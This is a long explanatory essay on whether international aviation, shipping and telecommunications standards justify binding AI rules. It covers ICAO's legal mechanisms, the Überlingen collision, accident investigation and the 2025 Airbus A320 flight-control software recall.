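# Aviation, shipping and telecommunications standards as a precedent for binding international AI rules

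## What is the argument from aviation, shipping and telecommunications?

International aviation, merchant shipping and radio all have binding rules, which states have a legal duty to follow. States accepted these rules largely to prevent accidents and to secure interoperability, the ability of systems built by different makers or run in different countries to work together. Since 2023, academics, companies and policy groups have cited the three sets of rules as a model for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

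Nuclear governance is a more familiar model for international AI rules than aviation, shipping or telecommunications. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an equivalent for very powerful AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check states' nuclear material. Other suggestions followed within months, including the civil aviation regime (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and judged nuclear models dominant, particularly in proposals about catastrophe and international security. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison puts too much weight on weapons.

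Aviation, shipping and radio offer a different footing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States accepted binding rules for aircraft, ships and radio in order to prevent accidents and to make systems work together.
2. They did so without treating the technology as a weapon.
3. Widely deployed, well-intended AI systems can fail together and across borders.
4. So binding international rules for AI can be justified even if alignment turns out to be easy.

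Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and researchers disagree about how hard it will be. The conclusion addresses people who expect it to be easy. Even if they are right and no AI system ever acquires aims that its makers did not give it, a system built and used without hostile purpose can still contain a bug, misread an unusual input or stop working when its data centre does.

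### The three organisations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states, created by the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its rules for civil flight fill 19 annexes to that convention and cover matters from pilots' licences to accident investigation. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, is responsible for the safety and security of international shipping and for preventing pollution from ships. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, states adopted its founding convention in Geneva in March 1948, but the organisation did not meet until January 1959. It now has 176 member states.

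The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the oldest of the three. States founded it in 1865 to manage the first international telegraph networks, and it now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies and other organisations as members. The ITU allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops the technical standards that let networks connect.

The early history fits premise 1 fairly well. Thompson and Snidal trace many nineteenth-century international organisations to the expansion of trade, which made states depend on one another in new ways. They describe the telegraph union and similar bodies as concerned mainly with technical matters and standards. This supports the part of the premise about making systems work together, but it is weaker evidence for the part about accidents, because stopping a telegram at a border doesn't put lives at risk in the way a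 shipping accident does.

### Treaties, binding standards and recommendations

A treaty is an agreement that binds the states that join it. A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product, service or procedure must be made or must perform, and it may be binding or voluntary. A binding standard usually gets its legal force from a treaty in which states authorize a body to write detailed rules. The states then do not need a new treaty each time a rule changes, such as a requirement for runway lights.

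ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safe or regular air navigation, and to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a Recommended Practice is "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Even with a Standard, a state may notify ICAO that its practice differs instead of changing it.

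Telecommunications has both binding and voluntary international rules. The Radio Regulations, which date from 1906, are a treaty that binds every ITU member. ITU says their purposes include preventing harmful interference between countries' radio services and keeping distress frequencies clear. ITU's more than 4,000 technical Recommendations for networks are voluntary, but operators generally follow them. ITU says this is because they are high-quality and guarantee that networks can connect.

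### Two reasons to want a common rule

Coordination problems help explain the success of those Recommendations. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule and nobody gains by being the only one to break it, though people may disagree about which rule to choose. Driving on one side of the road is the standard example. Once most drivers keep right, a driver who keeps left endangers himself, so the rule needs little policing.

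A cooperation problem is harder, because everyone gains if everyone complies, but each gains more by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Suppose a group of states agrees that every ship must carry costly safety equipment. Each state can then win business for its own shipowners by quietly exempting them. A recommendation probably won't sustain such an agreement, which needs a way to detect and penalize cheating.

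In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal link cooperation problems and coordination problems to two kinds of side effect. Cooperation problems arise from ordinary externalities, which are costs that one party's activity puts on others, as pollution does. Coordination problems arise from network externalities, where a system becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it.

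AI rules could involve either coordination or cooperation. A shared format for reporting AI incidents looks like coordination. A rule that developers must test a model for three months before release looks like cooperation, because a state that waives it gets the product first. Chesterman (2025) observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. If that is right, at least some AI rules pose a cooperation problem, and the easy successes of network standards are a poor guide to them.

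### What it means to fail together

Premise 3 depends on correlated failure, which means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two neighbours have mains-powered alarm clocks, and each clock fails on one morning in 100. If the failures are independent, both clocks fail on one morning in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If every failure is caused by a power cut that affects both houses, both clocks fail on one morning in 100.

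Each clock is as reliable as before, and testing either one alone would find nothing new. The harm comes from both failing at the same time. If the line served a whole town, the bus drivers, teachers and nurses would all be late on the same day, with nobody free to cover for the others.

In AI, the equivalent of the shared line would be a monoculture, in which many users depend on the same system or on systems that share key parts. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people anywhere can reach many AI models online or download open copies, which gives the models an immediate global effect. However, most of the cross-border harms it lists, such as propaganda and targeted phishing, are deliberate, while the argument from aviation depends on accidental harms that are both large and joint. A model with users in a hundred countries could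 conceivably cause such harms, but how often this happens has to be measured.

### Who invokes the precedent, and who doubts it

Trager and colleagues make the fullest academic use of the argument. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether states, not firms, meet agreed oversight standards. Its design is based on ICAO, IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues add ITU as a model for a body that would guard against both misuse and accidents.

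Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects expert case studies of ICAO and several other institutions. It concludes that choosing the best analogy matters less than the separate jobs AI governance requires, such as setting standards or watching for new risks. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by an expert group, comes closest to premise 1. It presents ICAO and IMO as answers to problems of transnational safety and interoperability, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions because AI systems are more autonomous, change faster and reach into more sectors.

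The groups behind these endorsements overlap. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-wrote the Trager proposal and co-leads the World Internet Conference group, and two of his co-authors on the proposal worked at Microsoft. The endorsers also tend to cite the institutions as models without making the whole four-step argument, and they don't separate accidents from misuse. Most of them defend something broader than the claim that binding rules would be worth having even if AI were well behaved.

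The Carnegie Endowment doubts the argument and favours a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping bodies, over a single institution. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, finds aviation most informative about incident reporting, but finds no complete template in aviation, finance or pharmaceuticals.

### Possible is not the same as needed

People who cite aviation often conflate the claim that binding international rules for a technology like AI are possible with the claim that AI needs them. The precedent is much better evidence for the first.

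Sovereign states have accepted binding international rules in aviation, shipping and telecommunications, and even one of these cases would be enough to answer someone who thinks they never do. The three fields need not closely resemble AI to be useful precedents. Hatz, writing about nuclear history, argues that a precedent can widen the range of proposals people take seriously, or warn them off an approach that failed, even when the technologies differ greatly. The remaining doubt is whether states are as willing to accept such rules now. According to a Microsoft publication, formal treaty commitments were more likely to gain support when ICAO was formed, as the Second World War was ending, than they are today.

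There is also some direct evidence that states can sign a binding AI treaty, though they have not yet signed one that resembles the rules for aircraft. The Council of Europe has produced what the World Internet Conference group calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, points out that the AI safety declarations governments made at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are not binding.

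To show that AI needs binding international rules, one has to establish that voluntary standards, national laws and firms' own interest in making products that work would leave too much harm unprevented. The history of aviation cannot establish that about AI. Telecommunications even provides a counterexample, because thousands of its Recommendations work without binding anyone.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI governance needs "not just laws" but also interoperability protocols like those of the International Organization for Standardization. It also warns that standards can entrench large firms and shut out small ones and those from poorer countries, a problem that would presumably get worse if the standards were compulsory. Trager and colleagues do argue that international rules are needed, but they base this on facts about AI. If each country regulated separately, some would have lax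 rules and the rest would have rules that didn't match, while competition pushes firms and states to take greater risks.

### Where the argument could fail

Premise 2 is the most open to objection because aircraft and radio had obvious military uses. Waqar Zaidi's history of the years 1920 to 1950, which Chesterman reviews, treats aviation alongside atomic energy in the search for international peace. A more defensible version of the premise is that states made rules for a technology's civilian use and left out its military use. Trager and colleagues propose the same division for AI, excluding systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This division may be harder to maintain for software because a hospital and an army can run the same model. The aviation regime also came to cover more than accidents. In 1970 ICAO called an extraordinary session on hijacking and other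 violence, and in 1974 its Council adopted a security annex.

Premise 3 could be true but too weak to support the argument. If AI systems rarely fail together, or cause only inconvenience when they do, the comparison with airliners and passenger ships is no longer persuasive.

*Physical AI* suggests that states could warn one another of faults across borders and coordinate corrective updates. They might do both without a treaty, particularly if the supplier of a faulty model can correct every copy it runs. The step from joint failure to binding rules therefore also needs the premise that states would do too little of this unless they bound themselves.

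Another concern is speed. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. The World Internet Conference group contrasts multilateral negotiations, which take years, with AI development cycles of months or even weeks. Aviation is also under some of this strain. *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2025) describes how drones and autonomous aircraft are now testing a regime that many have long regarded as a model for international cooperation.

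The word "binding" may also overstate the force of these standards. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe interpreting and implementing its standards as each state's sovereign responsibility. ICAO audits states' safety oversight but, as Microsoft's authors note, has no direct power to enforce its rules. Member states check on one another and decide for themselves whether to restrict access to their markets when they find a failing, so the force of an aviation standard depends a good deal on their willingness to restrict each other's airlines.

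## How do aviation's safety rules come to bind states?

Aviation's safety rules get their legal force from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. The treaty contains few technical rules itself, but it sets out how a council of states within the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can write detailed standards for every member. A state may lawfully follow a different practice if it notifies ICAO, but other states may then refuse to accept its aircraft and pilots.

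### From Paris to Chicago

An earlier treaty, the Paris Convention of October 1919, was stricter. It recognised each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory and created a commission that could amend the treaty's technical annexes by a three-quarters vote. An amendment bound every member, including those that had voted against it. Roughly thirty states joined, but the United States signed and never ratified, and the Soviet Union stayed out.

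In 1944 the US government invited allied and neutral states to Chicago that November to negotiate a replacement. According to von Ziegler's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* (2012), 37 of the 52 participating states signed the new treaty on 7 December. The delegates agreed fairly easily on matters like pilots' licences and aircraft markings, but they quarrelled over traffic rights, the right to pick up and set down paying passengers in another country.

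The United States had most of the world's long-range transport aircraft and wanted airlines to compete freely on international routes. Britain had spent the war building bombers and fighters and expected to lose that competition, so it wanted an international authority to share out routes and control how often each airline flew. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed international ownership of the main routes. Canada looked for a compromise, but the delegates at the conference never agreed on one.

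The delegates therefore left traffic rights almost entirely out of the main treaty. Under Article 6, an airline needs a state's permission to run a scheduled service there. One of two optional side agreements let airlines fly across a country or land to refuel, and the other let them carry passengers between member states. Few governments accepted the second, and the United States withdrew from it in 1946. Since then states have mostly traded these rights in two-country deals, a system that Microsoft's case study of ICAO, by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, describes as patchy and arguably protectionist. A trace of the Australian proposal survives in Article 55, which permits ICAO's Council to study international ownership of trunk routes.

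Commerce also shaped the parts everyone agreed on. Article 44 of the Chicago Convention lists ICAO's aims, which include safety, preventing "economic waste caused by unreasonable competition" and giving every state a fair chance to operate international airlines. Article 15 forbids a state to charge foreign aircraft more than its own for using an airport. States wanted to sell flights abroad, and for that they needed other governments to accept their certificates. The first premise of the argument from aviation, that states accepted the rules to prevent accidents and make systems work together, is therefore incomplete. It probably also helped that states could agree on runway markings without first settling their dispute about routes.

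### How ICAO makes a standard

Since January 2003, ICAO has required large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. A standard like this starts as a proposal to solve a problem. According to *Making SARPs*, a guide from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), the proposal may come from ICAO, a state or an international organisation such as IFATCA.

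The proposal then goes to the Air Navigation Commission. Its nineteen members are specialists whom states nominate and the Council appoints. The Commission gives the drafting to a technical panel. According to Microsoft, there are 17 panels, each with its own subject, such as dangerous goods or remotely piloted aircraft. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* describes the panel members as experts from states and international organisations. They are there for their technical knowledge, although Heffernan and Schwartz concede that the work is "never entirely apolitical".

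The drafters of a standard for collision-avoidance systems have to decide which aircraft must carry one, how much warning it must give, and what radio signals it must use. When two aircraft are converging, their devices must agree that one will climb while the other descends, even if different companies built them. If a device met only its own maker's specification, both aircraft could be told to climb or both to descend.

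The Commission reviews the draft and sends it to governments and industry for comment. Its final recommendation includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article in ICAO's magazine, Uniting Aviation. A standard takes about two years, most of which goes into this work before the Council votes.

The full membership elects 36 states to the Council every three years. The election must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, to the largest contributors of navigation facilities and to every major region. No delegate may have a financial interest in an international airline. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the Council, or 24 votes, and no state has a veto.

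Under Article 90, the Council then sends the text to every member. The text takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, "unless in the meantime a majority of the contracting States register their disapproval". With 193 members, 97 governments would have to object to block it, and a government that does nothing has in effect consented. Twenty-four governments can thus make a rule for all 193 without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

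The standard still has to enter national law, because ICAO cannot give orders to a pilot or an airline. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally copies ICAO's standards into its own regulations. Sometimes another agency has to act, as when ICAO adopted a standard on aircraft engine emissions and the Environmental Protection Agency had to make a new US rule. The duty to consult the public can delay this step, according to a Microsoft paper.

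### How binding a standard is

In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, each state promises to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its aviation rules. Under Article 38, a state that "finds it impracticable to comply" with a standard, or "deems it necessary" to keep a different rule, "shall give immediate notification" to ICAO. When ICAO amends an existing standard, a state that won't follow the change has sixty days to report this. ICAO then informs all the other members of the difference.

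Lawyers disagree about how far these articles bind states. Von Ziegler holds that states have no duty to put a standard into national law, even after the members have let it take effect. He reads Article 38 as a right to opt out, and his only exception is the rules of the air, which govern how aircraft fly and avoid one another. Heffernan and Schwartz, in the Microsoft volume, call standards "presumptively mandatory".

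The wording gives von Ziegler a good deal of support. "Practicable" can be read loosely, and each state decides for itself whether it "deems" a different rule necessary. But Article 38 would be pointless if states could simply ignore a standard. A state that neither complies nor notifies has broken a treaty duty, and Article 54 requires the Council to report infractions to the other members. Article 69 expressly provides that a state commits no infraction by ignoring the Council's recommendations about inadequate airports and navigation services, but the drafters wrote no such exemption for standards.

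A standard is perhaps best described as binding by default, because a state is bound unless it openly declines. States cannot decline ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where Article 12 applies them directly. No state has sovereignty over that airspace, so there is no national rule to put in their place.

Article 33 helps explain why many states comply when they could decline. A certificate or licence from the state where an aircraft is registered "shall be recognized as valid" by every other member, provided the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards". If a state requires less training for its airline pilots than the standard demands, it can give notice of the difference and the pilots can keep flying at home, but other members no longer have to accept their licences. Under Articles 39 and 40, the state must list the shortfall on each licence, and the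 pilots need permission from each country they enter.

A state that lowers its safety requirements saves its airlines money but puts their foreign routes at risk. The threat of losing those routes is a strong deterrent for a country that depends on international traffic, but a weak one for a country whose airlines fly mostly at home. It also works only if other governments can find out how reliable a state's certificates are.

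### Audits and market access

ICAO's audits supply some of that information. Its auditors examine a state's aviation laws, its licensing and its ability to resolve safety problems, while national authorities inspect airlines and airports. The audits focus on the state's oversight because foreign governments rely on the national regulator's certificates, and a weak regulator makes all of those certificates suspect. An audit may identify what ICAO calls a "Significant Safety Concern". Trager and colleagues explain that this means the state may be unable to oversee airlines, airports, aircraft or navigation services properly.

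The Chicago Convention also provides formal penalties. The Council can decide disputes between members, subject to appeal. The Assembly must suspend the vote of a state that defaults on its duties under this procedure, and members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. These powers matter little from day to day. According to Microsoft's authors, states bring few disputes to ICAO, and the Council rules on even fewer, because bilateral air services agreements offer a quicker way to settle them.

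States with large aviation markets apply most of the pressure, through market access conditions that keep out foreign aircraft that do not meet an agreed standard. The FAA conducts its own audits of other countries and places each in Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards or Category 2 if it does not. In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA gave Mexico's regulator technical help and restored the country to Category 1 in September 2023.

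The European Union mainly targets individual airlines, listing carriers with serious safety deficiencies and banning them from its airports. China has tied the validity of foreign licences to ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues quote Article 181 of its Civil Aviation Law, as it stood in 2023, which repeated the condition in Article 33 of the Chicago Convention almost word for word. China has since revised that law, and the new version took effect on 1 July 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Civil Aviation Law of the People's Republic of China*. Foreign airlines must also pass a Chinese operating review before they can fly passengers there, under the Ministry of Transport's *外国公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2017).

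Good results in such reviews can lead to mutual recognition, in which states accept each other's certificates without repeating the tests. The United States and the European Union do this under an agreement that declares their rules sufficiently compatible.

In international politics, a state that punishes a rule-breaker often bears the burden alone, while all states share the benefit. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because a government that keeps out an unsafe airline protects its own passengers and the people under the flight path, so it has reason to act even if no other government does. Its own airlines may also gain from losing a competitor, which makes abuse possible, but the excluded state can cite the agreed ICAO standard to contest the decision. States still differ in how much pressure they can apply, since a US downgrade hurts Mexico far more than a Mexican downgrade would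 hurt the United States.

States have less to gain from barring airlines over emissions than over safety, because emissions affect the whole world and keeping out a high-emission airline does little to protect the state that does it. ICAO moved slowly on emissions, so the EU designed its own emissions trading scheme to cover foreign airlines. ICAO then produced a compromise, a carbon offsetting scheme with a voluntary phase through 2026 and a mandatory one from 2027. China and Russia declined to commit to the voluntary phase. According to Microsoft's paper, if the compromise fails, states may go back to acting alone, which could weaken ICAO's authority over safety as well.

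### The Überlingen collision

A common equipment standard does not guarantee that people will use the equipment the same way. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft, both with working collision-avoidance systems, were flying at the same height over southern Germany, near Überlingen. A Swiss company controlled that airspace from Zurich, where one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested.

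The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed the system's instruction. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who told them again to descend without knowing what instructions the systems had issued. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, and all 71 people on board died.

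Either order could have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it. The two devices had coordinated correctly, but their design relied on both crews complying. The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and the device as a backup, while the Boeing's crew had learned to follow the device.

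In 2004, German investigators blamed the organisation of the Zurich control centre as well. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning on the controller's screen and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging but could not get through to Zurich. But the investigators also found gaps and contradictions in ICAO's rules for the device, and in the national rules and manuals based on them. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, when one crew obeyed its controller and the other obeyed its device.

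In October 2002, before their final report, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the device whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its flight procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow the device over the controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO later required all collision-avoidance systems to have improved software by January 2017. The software is better at reversing its orders when one aircraft is not complying.

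Überlingen shows that interoperability and safety are hard to separate as reasons for common rules. Pilots lacked a simple convention about whom to obey, and either choice would have been better than none. This was a coordination problem, and the mismatch killed 71 people. The remedy also suggests that a rule need not be strictly binding to matter. ICAO put the new rule in its "procedures for air navigation services", which rank below standards. The Council approves these procedures and recommends them to states, without going through Article 90.

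### Finding causes without assigning blame

The Überlingen rule changed because investigators worked out what had happened and published their findings. Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires the state where an accident occurs to investigate it if there is a death, a serious injury or a sign of a serious technical defect. That is why Germany investigated a collision between a Russian and a Bahraini-registered aircraft under Swiss control. Article 26 also lets the state of registration send observers. Annex 13, which ICAO first adopted in 1951, goes further and lets the states of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer take part through their own representatives.

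Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Any court case or disciplinary process must be separate. States must restrict other uses of cockpit recordings and witness statements unless a competent authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that a controller who expects a prosecutor to read his statement will say as little as possible, so the fault will remain uncorrected for later crews.

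The state leading the investigation should send out a preliminary report within thirty days and, if it can, publish a final one within a year. Its investigators may address safety recommendations to any state, which then has ninety days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. The recipient may refuse, but its refusal goes on record and would be embarrassing if a similar accident followed.

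People can still be prosecuted when an investigation separates causes from blame. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen deaths. Three years earlier, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller. An investigation that does not name a culprit can seem evasive to the bereaved, and a clear account of causes will often point to particular people anyway. Article 26 also requires a country to follow ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit", so its prosecutors may keep a right to the evidence.

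The investigation procedure in Annex 13 does not guarantee that states will agree on the cause of a crash. After an EgyptAir flight crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, US investigators attributed the crash to a co-pilot's actions, while Egypt's authorities argued that the cause was a mechanical fault. Both governments had a reputation to protect, Egypt as the home of the airline and the United States as the home of the manufacturer. Because Annex 13 gave both access to the evidence, outsiders could at least compare the two accounts.

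### What the audit scores and accident rates show

ICAO scores each state by the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. In the early 2020s, after decades of common standards, the world average was still a little under 70 per cent. The score measures a state's ability to oversee aviation safety, not the share of its flights that are safe. A missing inspector or an outdated regulation can lower it, and an airline may be better or worse than its regulator.

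Flying is nevertheless very safe. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026). The 387 deaths that ICAO counted that year come to about one for every 13 million passengers. The recent figures for scheduled commercial flights do not all move in the same direction:

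| Year | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 387 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a release by ICAO (2025). For 2025, Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives the lower accident rate and reports that fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Deaths still rose, mainly because an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad in June 2025. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the deaths to that crash.

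Even the fall from ten fatal accidents to four may be partly luck. If flying was equally risky in both years and the number of flights was about the same, each of the 14 accidents was as likely to happen in one year as in the other. A split of ten to four, or a more uneven one, would then occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. A longer run of years would be a much better guide to whether flying has become safer.

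A long decline in accidents would not show how much ICAO contributed to it. Nearly every state is a member, so there is no comparable group of countries without the rules. Jet engines, flight simulators and better weather forecasts arrived during the same decades, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Comparing states by audit score has a similar problem, because a rich country tends to have a competent regulator as well as newer aircraft and better-equipped airports.

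The Überlingen collision is stronger evidence about cause, although it is only one case. Investigators found a contradiction in the rules, traced how it had contributed to the collision and prompted ICAO to remove it. The worldwide figures show only that common safety rules have not stopped aviation from growing into an industry that carries billions of people a year at very low risk.

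## How does aviation deal with one fault in thousands of aircraft?

In late November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to correct a fault in about 6,000 Airbus aircraft before flying them again. The aircraft all ran the same version of a flight-control program, so they shared any weakness in it. The case is probably aviation's closest parallel to well-intended AI systems failing together, although investigators have linked only one incident to the fault.

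### The chain of warnings

Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention covers airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly. It divides responsibility between the state of design, which certified the type of aircraft, and the state of registry, where an individual aircraft is registered. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) sets out how information passes between them:

1. When a state first registers an aircraft of a foreign type, it notifies the state of design, which then knows where to send warnings.
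2. Airlines and maintenance companies report faults to their own regulator, and the state of registry makes sure that the reports reach the company responsible for the design.
3. The state of design sends the states of registry any information it has found necessary for the aircraft's continued safety.
4. Each state of registry adopts that information as it stands, or assesses it and takes appropriate action.

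The warning in step 3 is often an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop using a part on every aircraft of a given type. Step 4 leaves each government in charge of its own airlines, so a European directive does not bind a US airline until the FAA, the US regulator, issues a matching order.

The duty to send warnings is also fairly narrow. Brazil pointed out to ICAO's Assembly, in *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), that the duty does not cover all the manuals and service bulletins that airlines use. Manufacturers supply much of that material under commercial contracts, so a company that stops dealing with a country's airlines can withhold a good deal of technical advice. The state of design must still pass on the mandatory warnings.

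### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

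The suspected part was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. US investigators watched its French maker, Thales, examine the JetBlue units. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all of them except radiation, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. A high-energy particle can pass through a chip and change a 0 in its memory to a 1. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

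The weakness existed only where one kind of ELAC hardware ran a recent software version, L104. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert it sent to airlines that day, warned that in the worst case the elevators could move violently enough to exceed the airframe's strength. Within hours, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which acts for EU states as the certifying authority, made the alert compulsory through *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at the end of 29 November. After that, airlines had to correct an affected aircraft before its next flight, although they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop.

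The FAA issued its own emergency order on 28 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that EASA had notified the agency of the danger under an agreement between the two authorities. Apart from a few listed exceptions, the order required airlines to comply with EASA's text, which made that text enforceable under US law. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation because of the urgency.

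About 60 per cent of the A320-family aircraft in service needed the correction, according to Aviation Daily's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). For most of them, mechanics reloaded the previous software, which Airbus estimated would take three hours. About 1,000 older aircraft needed hardware changes. American Airlines had corrected all but four of its 209 affected aircraft by the morning of 29 November. The Colombian airline Avianca, with 70 per cent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the correction, according to an Airbus figure cited in Daleo's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

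The fault took four weeks to find and about three days to correct. The aircraft kept flying during the search, and on 11 November a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising height to nearly ten times its normal level, which SIDC describes as the highest in almost 20 years. Because a solar storm reaches many aircraft at once, it could have caused several failures on the same day, before anyone knew that the aircraft shared a weakness.

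The cause remains uncertain. SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still lists the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Regulators acted on a suspicion, which was easy to justify because the FAA estimated labour costs at $255 per aircraft and the worst outcome was an airliner breaking up in flight.

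### What made the recall possible

Four conditions let regulators correct thousands of aircraft within days:

- Every airliner is on a national register, and airlines and manufacturers know which parts and software each one carries. The FAA could tell that its order covered 2,007 US aircraft and that about 550 of them might need work.
- One identifiable company was responsible for the design. Airbus had the equipment to investigate the fault and the authority to write repair instructions.
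- Regulators had the legal power to stop people using the product. Under EU law, nobody may operate an aircraft except as an applicable directive requires.
- Airlines had a safe earlier version to go back to.

Having an earlier version to go back to saved the most time, and regulators could not have counted on that. Airbus's records link L104 to a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so going back presumably removed some protection the update was meant to add. The July 2026 directive also allows airlines to install other approved versions.

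It also helped that some A320s had older software or different hardware, so the fault never reached the whole fleet. Airlines sometimes delay updates for this reason. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reported that bugs had led US carriers to avoid updating their flight-management software. One of the faults then in the news could disconnect an automatic guidance system during an aborted landing, and the FAA was investigating it, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Waiting lets an airline learn from problems at other airlines, but leaves old faults in place longer.

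### The one-in-a-billion target

Regulators try to catch dangerous faults before an aircraft enters service. When they certify a design, they expect the manufacturer to show that each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing has an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from regulators' target of no more than one catastrophic accident caused by system failures in every 10 million flight hours. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, divides that allowance equally among the conditions that could cause such an accident. Nobody could know how many there were until engineers had analysed the whole aircraft, so regulators assumed 100. Sassofia (2024), a training company that restates EASA's guidance, says they chose this number "arbitrarily". Dividing the allowance by 100 limits each condition to one occurrence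 in a billion flight hours.

A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 18 million hours a year in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one per billion flight hours would then cause 0.018 expected events a year, or one in about 56 years. If each aircraft really had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have an expected 1.8 catastrophic failures a year.

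The guidance also describes these failures in words, as events so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of the type, and Sassofia repeats this definition. The definition doesn't quite match the number for a very successful aircraft. Over 30 years, the fleet in the example would have 0.54 expected events from a single condition, which is close to an even chance of at least one. The number is also an average, so it is the same whether one aircraft fails every 56 years or ten fail together every 560.

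A manufacturer cannot confirm the figure by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. This doesn't work well for software, which never wears out and fails in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. For software, regulators rely mainly on rules about how companies write, check and test it. The strictest rules apply to programs whose failure could be catastrophic.

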